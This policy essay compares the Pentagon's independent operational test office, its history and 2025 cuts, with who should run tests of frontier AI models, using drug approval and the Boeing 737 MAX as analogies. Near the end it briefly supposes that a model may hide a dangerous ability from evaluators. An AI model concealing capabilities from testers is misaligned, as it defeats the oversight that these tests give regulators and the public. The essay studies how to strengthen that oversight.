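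The test director's post already existed on paper when the Bradley live-fire tests became a scandal in Congress. The 1983 law had protected the operational tester well enough, but it had not put the director in charge of live-fire testing. Hutchison writes that in November 1986 the head of developmental testing set up an office to oversee it. Congress moved that job to the test director only in October 1994.

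### How the office performed

The office's first years were disappointing. *Weapons Testing* (Chelimsky 1988), by another GAO official, presented a review of six weapons whose operational tests the office had overseen. For four of the six, the operators were not typical, most often because they were exceptionally skilled or experienced people, known as "golden crews". In every case the test put too little realistic stress on the equipment. During one test, a contractor's technician walked into the crew area uninvited and advised the crew in the middle of a mission, even though the director's staff were monitoring the test on site.

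The office had reported that testing was adequate for at least part of the system in all six cases, but the evidence supported that judgment in only one. GAO found many statements that overrated a weapon and none that underrated one. Carelessness alone should have produced some errors in both directions.

One case involved LANTIRN, a pair of pods that help aircraft navigate and find targets at night. The director's office told the Air Force that tests did not justify full production of the targeting pod. It then offered to delay its report to Congress for as long as the Air Force bought no more than 81 pods a year. The Air Force had already planned to buy 81 in the first year of full production, so it kept to its schedule and avoided an unfavorable report. Chelimsky also found a case with a better outcome, in which the office judged an Army scout helicopter effective in only one of its three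 planned roles and the Pentagon bought 179 instead of the 578 the Army had requested. But three other Pentagon offices had also criticized the helicopter, so it was unclear how much the director's view had influenced the decision.

These were early tests, and GAO could not say whether they were better or worse than those before 1983. But they do show that a director might not want to be blunt even when the law made it safe.

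Nine years later the situation was much better. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined 13 weapons and concluded that the office's oversight had made realistic and thorough testing more likely. It said the office's effectiveness rested on its independence, which gave it the authority to report directly to Congress. Even the heads of the services' test agencies, who often complained that the director demanded too many tests, supported having an independent office. Some of their staff said it was easier to voice unpopular findings when the director separately backed them up.

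Repairs can take years, as they did with the M1A2 tank. In its initial operational test in 1993, the turret moved without a command, the machine gun fired by accident, and hot surfaces burned people who touched them. The Army's testers judged the tank suitable for service, but the director did not. The Army claimed that further operational testing was unnecessary, but the director got the Secretary of Defense to require it. Some of the faults appeared again in 1995, so the Army suspended the test and changed the design once more. When testing resumed in July 1996, the safety problems were gone. The Pentagon had approved full-rate production despite the director's adverse report, but the tank was fixed because the director insisted on another test.

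The Navy and the director's office disagreed about what to test on the P-8A Poseidon, a Navy aircraft based on the Boeing 737. The Navy first planned to check engineering requirements, such as whether the aircraft could fly a given distance with a given load. The director's office rejected the plan because it did not cover the aircraft's two main jobs, hunting submarines and gathering intelligence over the ocean. The Navy's own operational testers agreed that the tests should cover both jobs. Realistic fleet exercises then revealed serious problems with the sensors, and the director judged the P-8A "not effective" for reconnaissance or for searching wide areas for submarines. The aircraft might well have passed under the first plan. POGO reported that, as of 2014, the Navy was still working on the faults and planned further tests.

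### Did the tests come too late?

An independent operational test usually needs a finished weapon, and by then the Pentagon has already made the expensive decisions. In 1970, the Blue Ribbon panel's staff thought it unlikely that testers could complete operational tests of major systems in time to make a "go-no go" recommendation on starting production, unless the Pentagon radically changed how it bought weapons. The staff wanted evaluation to begin with the first statement of what a weapon was for, and to use analysis and component tests until a complete system was ready to try.

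Hutchison argues that four decades of concern with independence had nearly the opposite effect from the one intended. His strongest evidence is a reorganization in 1999. Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, and Philip Coyle, the test director, agreed that "serious testing" should start early in a program. Gansler then abolished the separate office that oversaw developmental testing, and most of the central test money went to the director. Hutchison says interest in developmental testing declined for the next ten years, until Congress re-established the office in 2009. Christopher Collins, a later head of developmental testing, blamed the strict separation of developmental and operational testing for the late discovery of faults.

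Critics like these are right that a fault costs more to fix once production has begun, but the final tester's independence is not the only reason faults are found that late. Developmental testing was already poor before the director existed. GAO's *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation* (1979) reviewed six weapons and found the testing inadequate, partly because people believed that bad results might delay or endanger a program. Pentagon officials chose to make the big transfer of money 16 years after the law.

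Stimson replies differently, citing the F-35 fighter, which had 871 unresolved deficiencies in 2020. It blames an overcomplicated design and an unrealistic schedule for pushing the aircraft into operational testing before it was ready. It also warns that testers who join a program early, as some reformers want, will come to have a stake in its success. That risk seems real, but mostly when testers become part of the development team. A tester can ask for early tests without helping to design the system. In the 1990s the director's office pressed for tests of how the blast of air beneath the V-22, an aircraft with tilting rotors, would affect people and equipment on the ground. The program moved those tests up from 1999 to 1997.

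## How the tester's independence was reduced

In a May 2025 memorandum, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the test director's office to shrink by more than half. He did not ask Congress to repeal anything, and nearly all the protections it wrote in 1983 remain law. The director can still refuse a test plan, demand the department's records and report to Congress. But the office now has far fewer people to do this work, and it lost access to its main store of test data for about two months.

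Open attacks on the office had failed. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the weapons industry's allies in Congress tried to abolish it in the defense bill for fiscal 1996. A draft of the 2015 bill would have barred it from unnecessarily delaying programs or raising their costs. Less direct changes did more to reduce oversight of testing, and some of them began long before 2025.

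### Earlier losses

Congress revived the Pentagon's office for developmental testing in 2009, after it had been gone for a decade. Two years later, the office had 63 authorized staff for about 250 programs and was struggling to cover them, according to GAO's *Weapons Acquisition Reform*. Testing officials thought it needed more influence and resources. They also said nobody had thoroughly analyzed how big it should be, so its supporters had no figure to defend in budget debates.

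Faster ways of buying weapons caused a different problem. By law the test director oversees major programs, those expected to cost more than $525 million to develop (in 2020 dollars) or $3 billion to buy (Albon 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*). But programs in the Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition", a route for rapid prototyping and fielding that skips many of the usual steps, do not automatically come under the director.

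In fiscal 2024, 97 programs had approval to use the middle tier, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary*. The office reviewed test strategies for 45 of them and judged eight inappropriate, mainly because they lacked the resources for realistic testing. It did not review strategies for the other 52, which were unfinished or unavailable. The office received $10.6 million that year to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

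The office's staff told GAO they were worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. GAO did not report a case of this, and some of the programs may not need the director's attention. Still, a test required before release can't stop a program that is able to avoid the requirement.

After September 11, 2001, the Pentagon had also kept the director's annual reports off its public website, though people could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, the director at the time, later told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking behind withholding one report was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". By then he favored putting the reports back online.

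In December 2021 the press reported that the office again planned to restrict information about weapons programs. This time it would label the information "controlled unclassified information", which covers material that is not secret but that officials may not share freely. Responsible Statecraft writes that the plan would have taken the reports out of public view and that a public backlash ended it. The plan relied on a gap in the law, because an older text of section 139 required an unclassified version only when the director's report was classified. The current text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires a version that contains neither classified nor controlled unclassified information.

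### The memorandum of May 27, 2025

Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to the troops quickly. He told the office to drop these functions and carry out its core legal duties with 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It could keep no more than one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials. Contracting officers had seven days to end all support from contract staff. After 60 days the office could ask for some of that support back, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

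Hegseth wrote that these measures would save more than $300 million a year, but he gave no breakdown. The pay of several dozen civil servants is far below that sum, so most of the saving presumably had to come from contracts. The office had between 100 and 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

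Hegseth also chose a new head for the office. Military Times reported that Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, took over from Raymond O'Toole, who had been acting director since January. In March 2026, Quade was still "performing the duties" of the director. The 1983 rules on appointing and removing a director gave little protection to an office under an acting head, and Hegseth could make the change in one paragraph of a memo.

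Several officials gave reporters another explanation, linking the cuts to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, which the administration expected to cost $175 billion. According to Bertrand's CNN report, *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, the office circulated a memo in late April that put Golden Dome on its oversight list. Days later, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency asked the office for a meeting. Albon's sources called the listing the final provocation after years of tension between the office and the military services. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome".

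The timing fits the officials' account but does not prove it, and all of them spoke anonymously. Anyone designing a test regime can leave the motive open, because a Secretary can use the same powers to trim a bloated office or to punish one for a test he dislikes.

### The case for the cuts

The office had taken on work that Congress never asked it to do. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary and Pentagon acquisition chief who thinks the office is valuable, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its scope had grown over the years. He also called it burdensome and said that scaling it back "might make some sense". DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists six programs the office runs under a Pentagon directive. One develops tools for planning strikes, and another studies how to reduce aircraft losses in combat. These programs may be useful, but the office doesn't need them to judge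 whether a new truck works.

The services' own testers also run most operational tests, and they had agreed with the director about the JLTV. Four months before the cuts, the Army accepted central oversight in its *Department of the Army Response* (2025) but argued that the services should manage test capabilities themselves. Parnell similarly argued that the reorganization gave the services "greater trust".

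In November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying and said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that troops who wait years for a weapon are also in danger, and that test reports don't show this danger. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from that December, gives this view some support. It found that 79 major programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. Programs often blamed delays on problems found in testing.

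GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated short cycles, use detailed digital models of the product and collect user feedback throughout. The policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely left these practices out. Some of the shortcomings were in department-wide policies for operational testing, which the director's office helps to write. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) had also called for a strategic shift in testing and changes to its oversight. The old arrangement was therefore slow and somewhat dated, and not every reform of it should be treated as an attack on independence.

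But unlike Hegseth, GAO recommended giving testers more to do, starting earlier in a program. It called testing the "canary in the coal mine" and attributed many delays to unrealistic plans that fail once a test exposes them. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO finished its draft before Hegseth's November order to reduce test oversight, so it did not assess that order.

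Efficiency also does not easily explain how Hegseth made the cuts. A manager who wanted a smaller office that still did its legal duties might have moved the six extra programs elsewhere and brought the test data in-house before cutting posts. Instead, the contract staff had to leave within a week, while the formal layoff notices went out in six batches between June and October.

Some critics overstated the immediate damage. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, predicted that those who remained would "unquestionably fail at their mission". In fiscal 2025 the office approved 28 test strategies and 87 individual test plans, compared with 24 and 65 the year before, and published 43 reports, compared with 47. It didn't become more lenient either. DOT&E judged only 4 of 11 weapons fully effective and 3 of 13 suitable, well below its averages for the previous nine years. The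 samples are small, and about two-thirds of the fiscal year, which ended in September, came before the memo, so much of the work behind those reports must have been under way already. The results are still decent evidence that the remaining staff were still willing to report unfavorable findings.

### What GAO counted a year later

GAO reviewed the reorganization in its second *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026), which lists the office's authorized civilian positions by unit. They add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The recovery was uneven across units. The unit for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 positions to 3 and then rose to 9, and the cyber program fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9. The land warfare unit, which covers vehicles like the JLTV, had 19 positions before the memo, 4 just after it and 5 in January.

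Other accounts start from different totals. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that the office had gone from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, citing the same GAO review (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026)). Press reports from May 2025 gave a staff of 94. The figures measure different things:

- The 126 is the office's full number of authorized civilian positions. Only 106 of them were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).
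- The 89 covers the front office, four warfare areas and the cyber program. The other 37 positions were probably in parts of the office that the reorganization closed, such as a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.
- The 94 counts people, and a defense official broke it down into 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The 82 is still lower than the 106 filled positions, perhaps because the official left out civilians whom the services employed.

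Depending on the starting point, then, the memo cut civilian positions by 66 or 76 percent, and cut the whole staff by about half.

The office's workload shrank as well. Its oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Dividing the list by GAO's unit-by-unit count gives a rough measure of how thinly the staff was spread:

| | Programs on the list | Authorized civilian positions | Programs per position |
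|---|---|---|---|
| Before the memo | 265 (September 2024) | 89 (May 2025) | 3.0 |
| Just after it | 173 (September 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 5.8 |
| After some rehiring | 173 (September 2025) | 45 (January 2026) | 3.8 |

The figure of 5.8 programs per position is probably too low for June 2025, because the office did not shorten its list until later that summer. The shorter list also accounts for much of the fall to 3.8, since an office can always lower this ratio by overseeing fewer programs. If the office had kept all 265 programs, 45 positions would have meant 5.9 programs each.

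The ratio also doesn't measure the quality of oversight. It counts posts, some of them administrative, and leaves out both the military staff and the contract analysts. It treats a nuclear submarine and a radio as the same amount of work. The staff's accounts are more useful. The action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach the troops with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a weapon to which this had happened, and it credited the reorganization with streamlining some processes.

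The shorter list is hard to judge too. GAO found that programs had left it because they had finished testing, merged with others or been canceled, but also because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Some stayed under live-fire oversight only. The list had shrunk before, from 322 programs in fiscal 2009, according to DOT&E, to 309 in fiscal 2014. But between 2021 and 2024 it stayed between 237 and 266 programs, and it then dropped by 92 in a single year.

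POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* covers only operational testing, where the list shrank from 251 programs in May 2025 to 152 at the end of July. One program removed was the Next Generation Squad Weapon, which includes the first wholly new standard rifle the Army has fielded since the M16 family. POGO counts the jamming of M16s issued to troops in Vietnam among the reasons Congress created the office. The director's next annual report still included an entry on the new rifle. The office shortened the list on the day of the confirmation hearing for Amy Henninger, the nominee for director, who declined to promise to honor congressional requests to oversee particular programs.

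### Analysts, data and rank

People outside the office's civil service staff held much of its technical knowledge. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center that works for the government, supplied analysts and managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When the contract support stopped, the action officers lost access to IDA's central data for about two months. Some of them were then trying to take over the programs of colleagues who had just left, when they would have needed the old test results most.

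The director kept the legal right to see every relevant record throughout those two months, but it was of little use while the people who ran the database had no contract. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs a data store of its own. The office also lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

The loss of senior posts also reduced the office's standing with the military services. Its deputy directors had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, which gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general, until Hegseth limited the office to one such executive. Action officers at GS-15, the highest grade of the ordinary civil service, took on the deputies' work on top of their own, without authority to supervise. Military Times reports that the current director is trying to turn the action officers' jobs into senior supervisory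 posts, though still at GS-15.

In a military department, a colonel running a weapons program can put off an action officer more easily than they can put off someone of a general's standing. According to passages of the GAO review that Warren and Norcross quote, the senior deputies had contributed to the services' view of the office's "relevance in decision-making". They also kept the office running when administrations and directors changed, which would have been especially useful during a year under acting heads.

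### What Congress did about it

Congress responded in December 2025 with section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The section requires the Secretary to ensure that each year's budget request is large enough for the director to carry out the office's duties. It also covers contracts for research centers such as IDA, but according to PolicyRisk's summary, support under those contracts depends on the Secretary providing the funds.

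This is stronger than the 1983 promise of enough professional staff, because it names an official who has to act. But that official is the Secretary, who had ordered the cuts and presumably thinks 30 civilians are enough. The section sets no minimum for staff or funding. Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027.

Congress defended the office only in part. The same month, it exempted new software programs from the usual gate and gave the director a duty to support the acquisition system. That duty is similar to the provision that failed in the 2015 bill.

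The 2026 appropriations act came with an instruction to report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. In their August 12 letter, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth 26 questions, including who had calculated the $300 million saving and whether the services or defense companies had helped decide which programs to remove from the list. They also complained that the department had not yet addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations from December, which weakens the argument that the cuts were part of modernizing Pentagon testing.

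The lawmakers wanted answers by August 26. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), published five days later, mentions no reply. In June, the office had told GAO that it was studying its workforce and workload, but that study would have been more useful before the memo.

### The reports leave the website

POGO found that the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on July 30, 2026. In May, the page still offered every report since 2000. Now only people with a Common Access Card, the identity card for military personnel, defense officials and some contractors, can use the official collection.

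The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered unclassified facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. A defense official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved the reports to a secure network, but did not say whether future ones would appear only there.

The worry about AI is reasonable in principle, since AI has made it much easier to combine facts that are harmless separately but revealing together, but it is a poor reason for this step. The files were still on the Pentagon's public website on August 17 for anyone who knew their addresses, and POGO has collected links to them. The change would hardly affect a foreign intelligence service, but a reporter or voter who wants to know whether a weapon works might well give up. The director can also put sensitive findings in a classified version, as Christie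 pointed out years ago.

POGO thinks the removal broke two laws. The first requires that Congress receive an unrestricted version of the annual report, but a department could obey it and still keep the report from the public. The second supports POGO's claim better because it requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must by law send to Congress.

Anthropic defended its redactions of METR's evidence in a similar way. Such claims are sometimes true, but they would also help a company hide something, and outsiders cannot check them without seeing the withheld material.

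### Weakening an office without repeal

The Pentagon reduced the office's power in five ways, and each left the main legal protection standing:

| What the office lost | What the law still provides | Why that was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Sufficient professional staff and, since 2025, a sufficient budget request | The law sets no minimum, and the Secretary judges what is sufficient |
| Data | Access to all the records the director needs | Outside contractors ran the database, and the Secretary could end their contracts |
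| Rank | A director whom the Senate confirms, with a direct line to the Secretary | Acting heads ran the office, and the deputies' senior posts had no protection in law |
| Scope | Operational testing and a report before a major program enters full production | Programs can use other buying routes, and the office can take many off its list |
| Publication | An unrestricted annual report to Congress, and public posting of such reports | Officials removed the links anyway, and nobody outside the department could quickly make them put the links back |

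A loss of scope is probably the hardest of these to notice. Layoffs make the news, and POGO found the missing web links within weeks. But an office does not write critical reports about weapons it never examines, so its record can look cleaner than that of an office with a broader scope. The same is true of AI evaluators. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for its ability to do AI research, and its summary did not show whether Anthropic was right about biological weapons.

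## Deciding which tests the developer runs and which an outsider runs

The Pentagon lets the people building a weapon run the early tests and has someone else run the final one. AI testing needs a more detailed rule, because the developer's engineers are often the people best able to run even the final tests, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

### The case for the developer

A developer's staff trained the model and know it better than anyone else does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, adds in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that an outsider who wants to repeat a test needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. But much of this advantage exists because the developer controls access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*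 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. A developer that imposes these limits can't fairly cite an outsider's poor results as a reason to do all the testing itself. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise to test for dangers in highly specialized or classified subjects.

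A developer can also start testing before the model is finished. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes testing for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately afterwards, and a company that finds a worrying ability halfway through can still change how it trains the model. But a developer who keeps adjusting a model until the scores look acceptable may end up with one that passes those tests and is still dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggests keeping some tests private and limiting their overlap with the tasks used in training. An outsider is the natural choice to hold the private tests, because if the developer holds them, nobody else can tell whether it looked at them while adjusting the model.

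The need for secrecy also seems to favor having the developer run the tests. Giving outsiders access creates more ways for the model, trade secrets or test materials to leak, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that sharing materials from these tests could spread the capabilities they are meant to detect. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under carefully controlled terms. Some of the most dangerous test material also belongs to governments, which cannot simply give it to a company.

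Only the developer can fix the problems a test finds, and it can fix them fastest when its own staff find them, so it has good reason to run tests itself. However, according to the Frontier Model Forum, attacks on safeguards show that training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially and leaves its harmful abilities accessible. A team that has spent weeks on such a fix will want to believe it worked, so someone else should run the retest.

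### The case for an outside body

An outsider is attractive mainly because it gains nothing from the release and can keep testing when the developer's testers might stop. But outsiders have interests too. An evaluator may depend on the developer for fees or for access to the next model. A public agency may grow close to the industry it oversees. GAO found that the Pentagon's test director overrated weapons in the office's early years, even though the office had no weapons to sell. An agency can also be too cautious, since people blame it for a disaster it allowed and seldom for a useful product it delayed.

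An outsider can compare models from different developers, whereas companies that test their own models may use such different methods that nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier AI models, has agreements with five developers and has run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder. It can give all five companies' models the same task. The comparison can still be unfair, because prompts and tools that bring out one model's full ability may suit another badly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* also points out that a developer that learns it is falling behind may sacrifice safety to catch up, which is an argument for showing the ranking to a regulator but not to competitors.

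Public trust is the vaguest argument for using an outside tester, but probably the one that governments care about most. Brundage and colleagues think people are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework". They doubt that publishing more would be enough, since many of the details should stay confidential and only an expert could interpret them. But if a respected evaluator spends a few days with a heavily restricted model and finds nothing, the public may feel safer with very little reason. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger and want every audit to state how far the auditor had to rely on the company's word.

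### What bias and poor access each cost

A simple calculation shows how much a biased or badly informed tester can weaken a test. Suppose developers want to release 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous.

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a skilled, honest evaluator who catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones will clear 10 dangerous models and 810 safe ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is then 10 ÷ 820, or 1.2%.

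Suppose an equally skilled evaluator suppresses half its alarms, perhaps by finding reasons to discount a high score. If it suppresses 45 of its 90 correct alarms and 45 of its 90 false ones, it clears 55 dangerous models and 855 safe ones. The share of cleared models that are dangerous rises to 55 ÷ 910, or 6.0%.

An honest outsider with poor access reports every model it flags but catches only 50% of the dangerous models. If it wrongly flags as many safe models as the skilled evaluator does, it clears 50 dangerous models and 810 safe ones, so 5.8% of the models it clears (50 ÷ 860) are dangerous.

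| Evaluator | Dangerous models it clears | Safe models it clears | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and honest | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Skilled, but suppresses half its alarms | 55 | 855 | 6.0% |
| Honest, but has poor access | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |

An independent tester without enough access can be as weak a check as a skilled tester who isn't independent. Either defect makes a cleared model almost five times as likely to be dangerous as one cleared by a tester with neither. The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the assumption that 10% of models are dangerous. If only 1% were, the three results would be 0.11%, 0.58% and 0.56%.

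One remedy is to release a model only if both flawed evaluators clear it. If their mistakes were unrelated, 3.5% of the cleared models would be dangerous, which is lower than with either evaluator alone but nearly three times the share with the skilled, honest one. This rule would also hold back about 130 safe models instead of 90. But the evaluators' mistakes would probably be related, because a model that hides an ability from one may well hide it from the other.

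Looking directly for suppressed alarms would be more effective. Suppose the outsider doesn't test the model but reads all the developer's test records and finds nine out of ten of the hidden alarms. On average, 14.5 of every 829 cleared models, or 1.7%, would then be dangerous. This outsider wouldn't need to be good at getting answers out of a model, but would need to know that the records are complete.

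### Drug approval: the company tests and the regulator checks

US drug approval works roughly this way. A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a drug on people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The company runs the trials itself, in three phases with growing numbers of subjects, and submits the results. The FDA's *Step 4* says the application must include reports on all the company's studies, data and analyses, and that the agency can refuse to consider an incomplete one. Specialists each review their own part of the application, inspectors visit trial sites to look for signs of fabricated, manipulated or withheld data, and a senior official makes the decision.

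Turner (2005), in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*, explains that the FDA's reviewers also go back to the plan the company filed before the trial, to see whether the company changed its hypothesis after seeing the results. They then get the raw data and try to reproduce the findings. Reviewers may also repeat the analysis on groups of patients they define themselves, according to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived FDA handbook.

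*Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* gives an example of what these checks can catch. A prominent article used six-month results to report that the painkiller celecoxib caused less major bleeding than similar drugs. The trial plan had specified one year, and regulators' analyses of the one-year results did not confirm the benefit. An AI developer could similarly mislead people by choosing, after the tests, which model version or how many attempts to report.

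The regulator also sees trials that the public never hears about. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared FDA reviews of 30 trials of four newer antidepressants with the journal articles about them. Journals reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, but only 7 of the 15 that were not positive. They published both successful trials of one of the drugs, vilazodone, and none of the five unsuccessful ones. The FDA knew the results of all seven when it approved the drug.

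A drug company has to show that its drug works, and a careless trial usually makes this harder. But a careless test for dangerous capabilities helps the AI developer, because it can miss them. Such tests are more like checks for side effects, which a small or short trial can easily miss. The FDA could read every record of such a trial without finding a side effect that nobody had looked for, but it can demand further studies. An outsider who checks an AI developer's records would need the same power.

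### Aircraft certification: the company also acts for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives companies a larger role. The law lets it delegate parts of certification, and at Boeing it relied on "authorized representatives", company employees who checked on the FAA's behalf that designs met its rules. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a sensor.

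The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, found that the representatives had not passed important safety information to the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of this result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing, but not with the FAA, about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

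No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result, according to the committee. A company can therefore follow every rule without telling its regulator about an alarming test result, unless a rule requires it to report such results.

An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, put more weight on the FAA's lack of knowledge. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) noted that most aviation authorities delegate work to industry, and concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited experience with key technical features of the aircraft. MCAS also became much more aggressive during development, and the certification documents were not kept up to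 date.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general similarly found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the way Boeing organized its delegated staff did not ensure that they were independent enough.

The investigations differ more in emphasis than on the facts. Boeing's representatives behaved like the skilled evaluator who suppresses alarms, and the FAA was an outsider with poor access. The FAA did little to look for the danger itself and relied on what Boeing told it, so it could not make up for what Boeing did not disclose. Its independence was also in doubt, because the House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on some safety questions.

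A company can improperly influence a test even when the regulator runs it. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, Boeing inappropriately influenced the simulator tests that the FAA later ran to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests were part of recertifying the aircraft.

A new AI regulator would probably be short of experts and tempted to let a company's safety team certify the company's models. The FDA's method seems much safer. The company still runs the tests, but it has to give the agency all its results, and its employees do not judge them on the agency's behalf.

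### Confirming a result or trying another method

Outsiders can check a developer's work without repeating all of it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "confirmation", in which an outsider examines the developer's own tests and reasoning, from "robustness" assessments, in which the outsider applies different methods. Each type of check can catch some mistakes and is likely to miss others:

| What the outsider does | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss |
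|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: reruns the developer's tests | Errors in running or scoring them; results that depend on exact wording or settings | Flaws in the design of the test |
| Confirmation: reviews the test design | Tests of general knowledge that pass for tests of dangerous skill; tests that are too easy or too hard | Mistakes that happen while the test is running |
| Confirmation: reviews the reasoning | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence; one-sided use of data | Differences between the documents and what really happens |
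| Different methods: runs its own capability tests | Abilities and risks that the developer did not look for | Anything that the outsider lacks the skill or access to find |
| Different methods: attacks the safeguards | Ways around them that real attackers might use | Attacks that nobody on the team thinks of |

In the calculation, confirmation could recover the 45 correct alarms that the biased evaluator hid. It would do little about the 10 dangerous models that the evaluator never caught, because an outsider who reruns a weak test should get the same low score. Finding those models requires a different method. If that method also finds nothing, the result is somewhat reassuring, depending on how good the outsider is.

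The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a limited confirmation may be enough for a model far below a threshold, and that a model near or above one might benefit from both kinds of check. This makes sense when experts are scarce. But the developer's own scores usually determine how far below the threshold a model is judged to be. Poor elicitation would lower those scores and so exempt the model from the check that might have exposed the mistake. To guard against this, an outsider should choose a few models that look safe and test them with its own methods.

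The Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues also disagree about who should choose the methods. The Forum describes developers involving outsiders when, and as deeply as, the developers expect to be most informative, and giving them only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria. They report that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because the Forum's members would be the companies examined and several of Brundage's coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI models. Brundage's position still seems stronger, because a developer that chooses an outsider's methods can steer the outsider away from weak points.

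The Forum describes another role for outsiders, "supplementation", in which specialists such as biologists help a developer design or run its own tests. This can greatly improve a test but does not make it independent, because the developer still decides what to do with the advice.

### A division of labor

These arguments point to a different arrangement for each type of test:

| Type of test | Who should run it | What the other party should do |
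|---|---|---|
| Automated tests during training | Developer | The outsider gets complete records and reruns a sample |
| Capability tests on the finished model, such as attacks on simulated networks | Both, each with its own methods | The developer's engineers help the outsider with elicitation but do not judge whether it was good enough |
| Trials in which people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help | Outsider, under a plan filed in advance | The developer supplies the helpful-only version and technical advice |
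| Attacks on the safeguards of the release version | Outsider | The developer repairs the weaknesses, and the outsider tests again |
| Tests that need classified knowledge | Government | The developer supplies the model, including a version with fewer safeguards |

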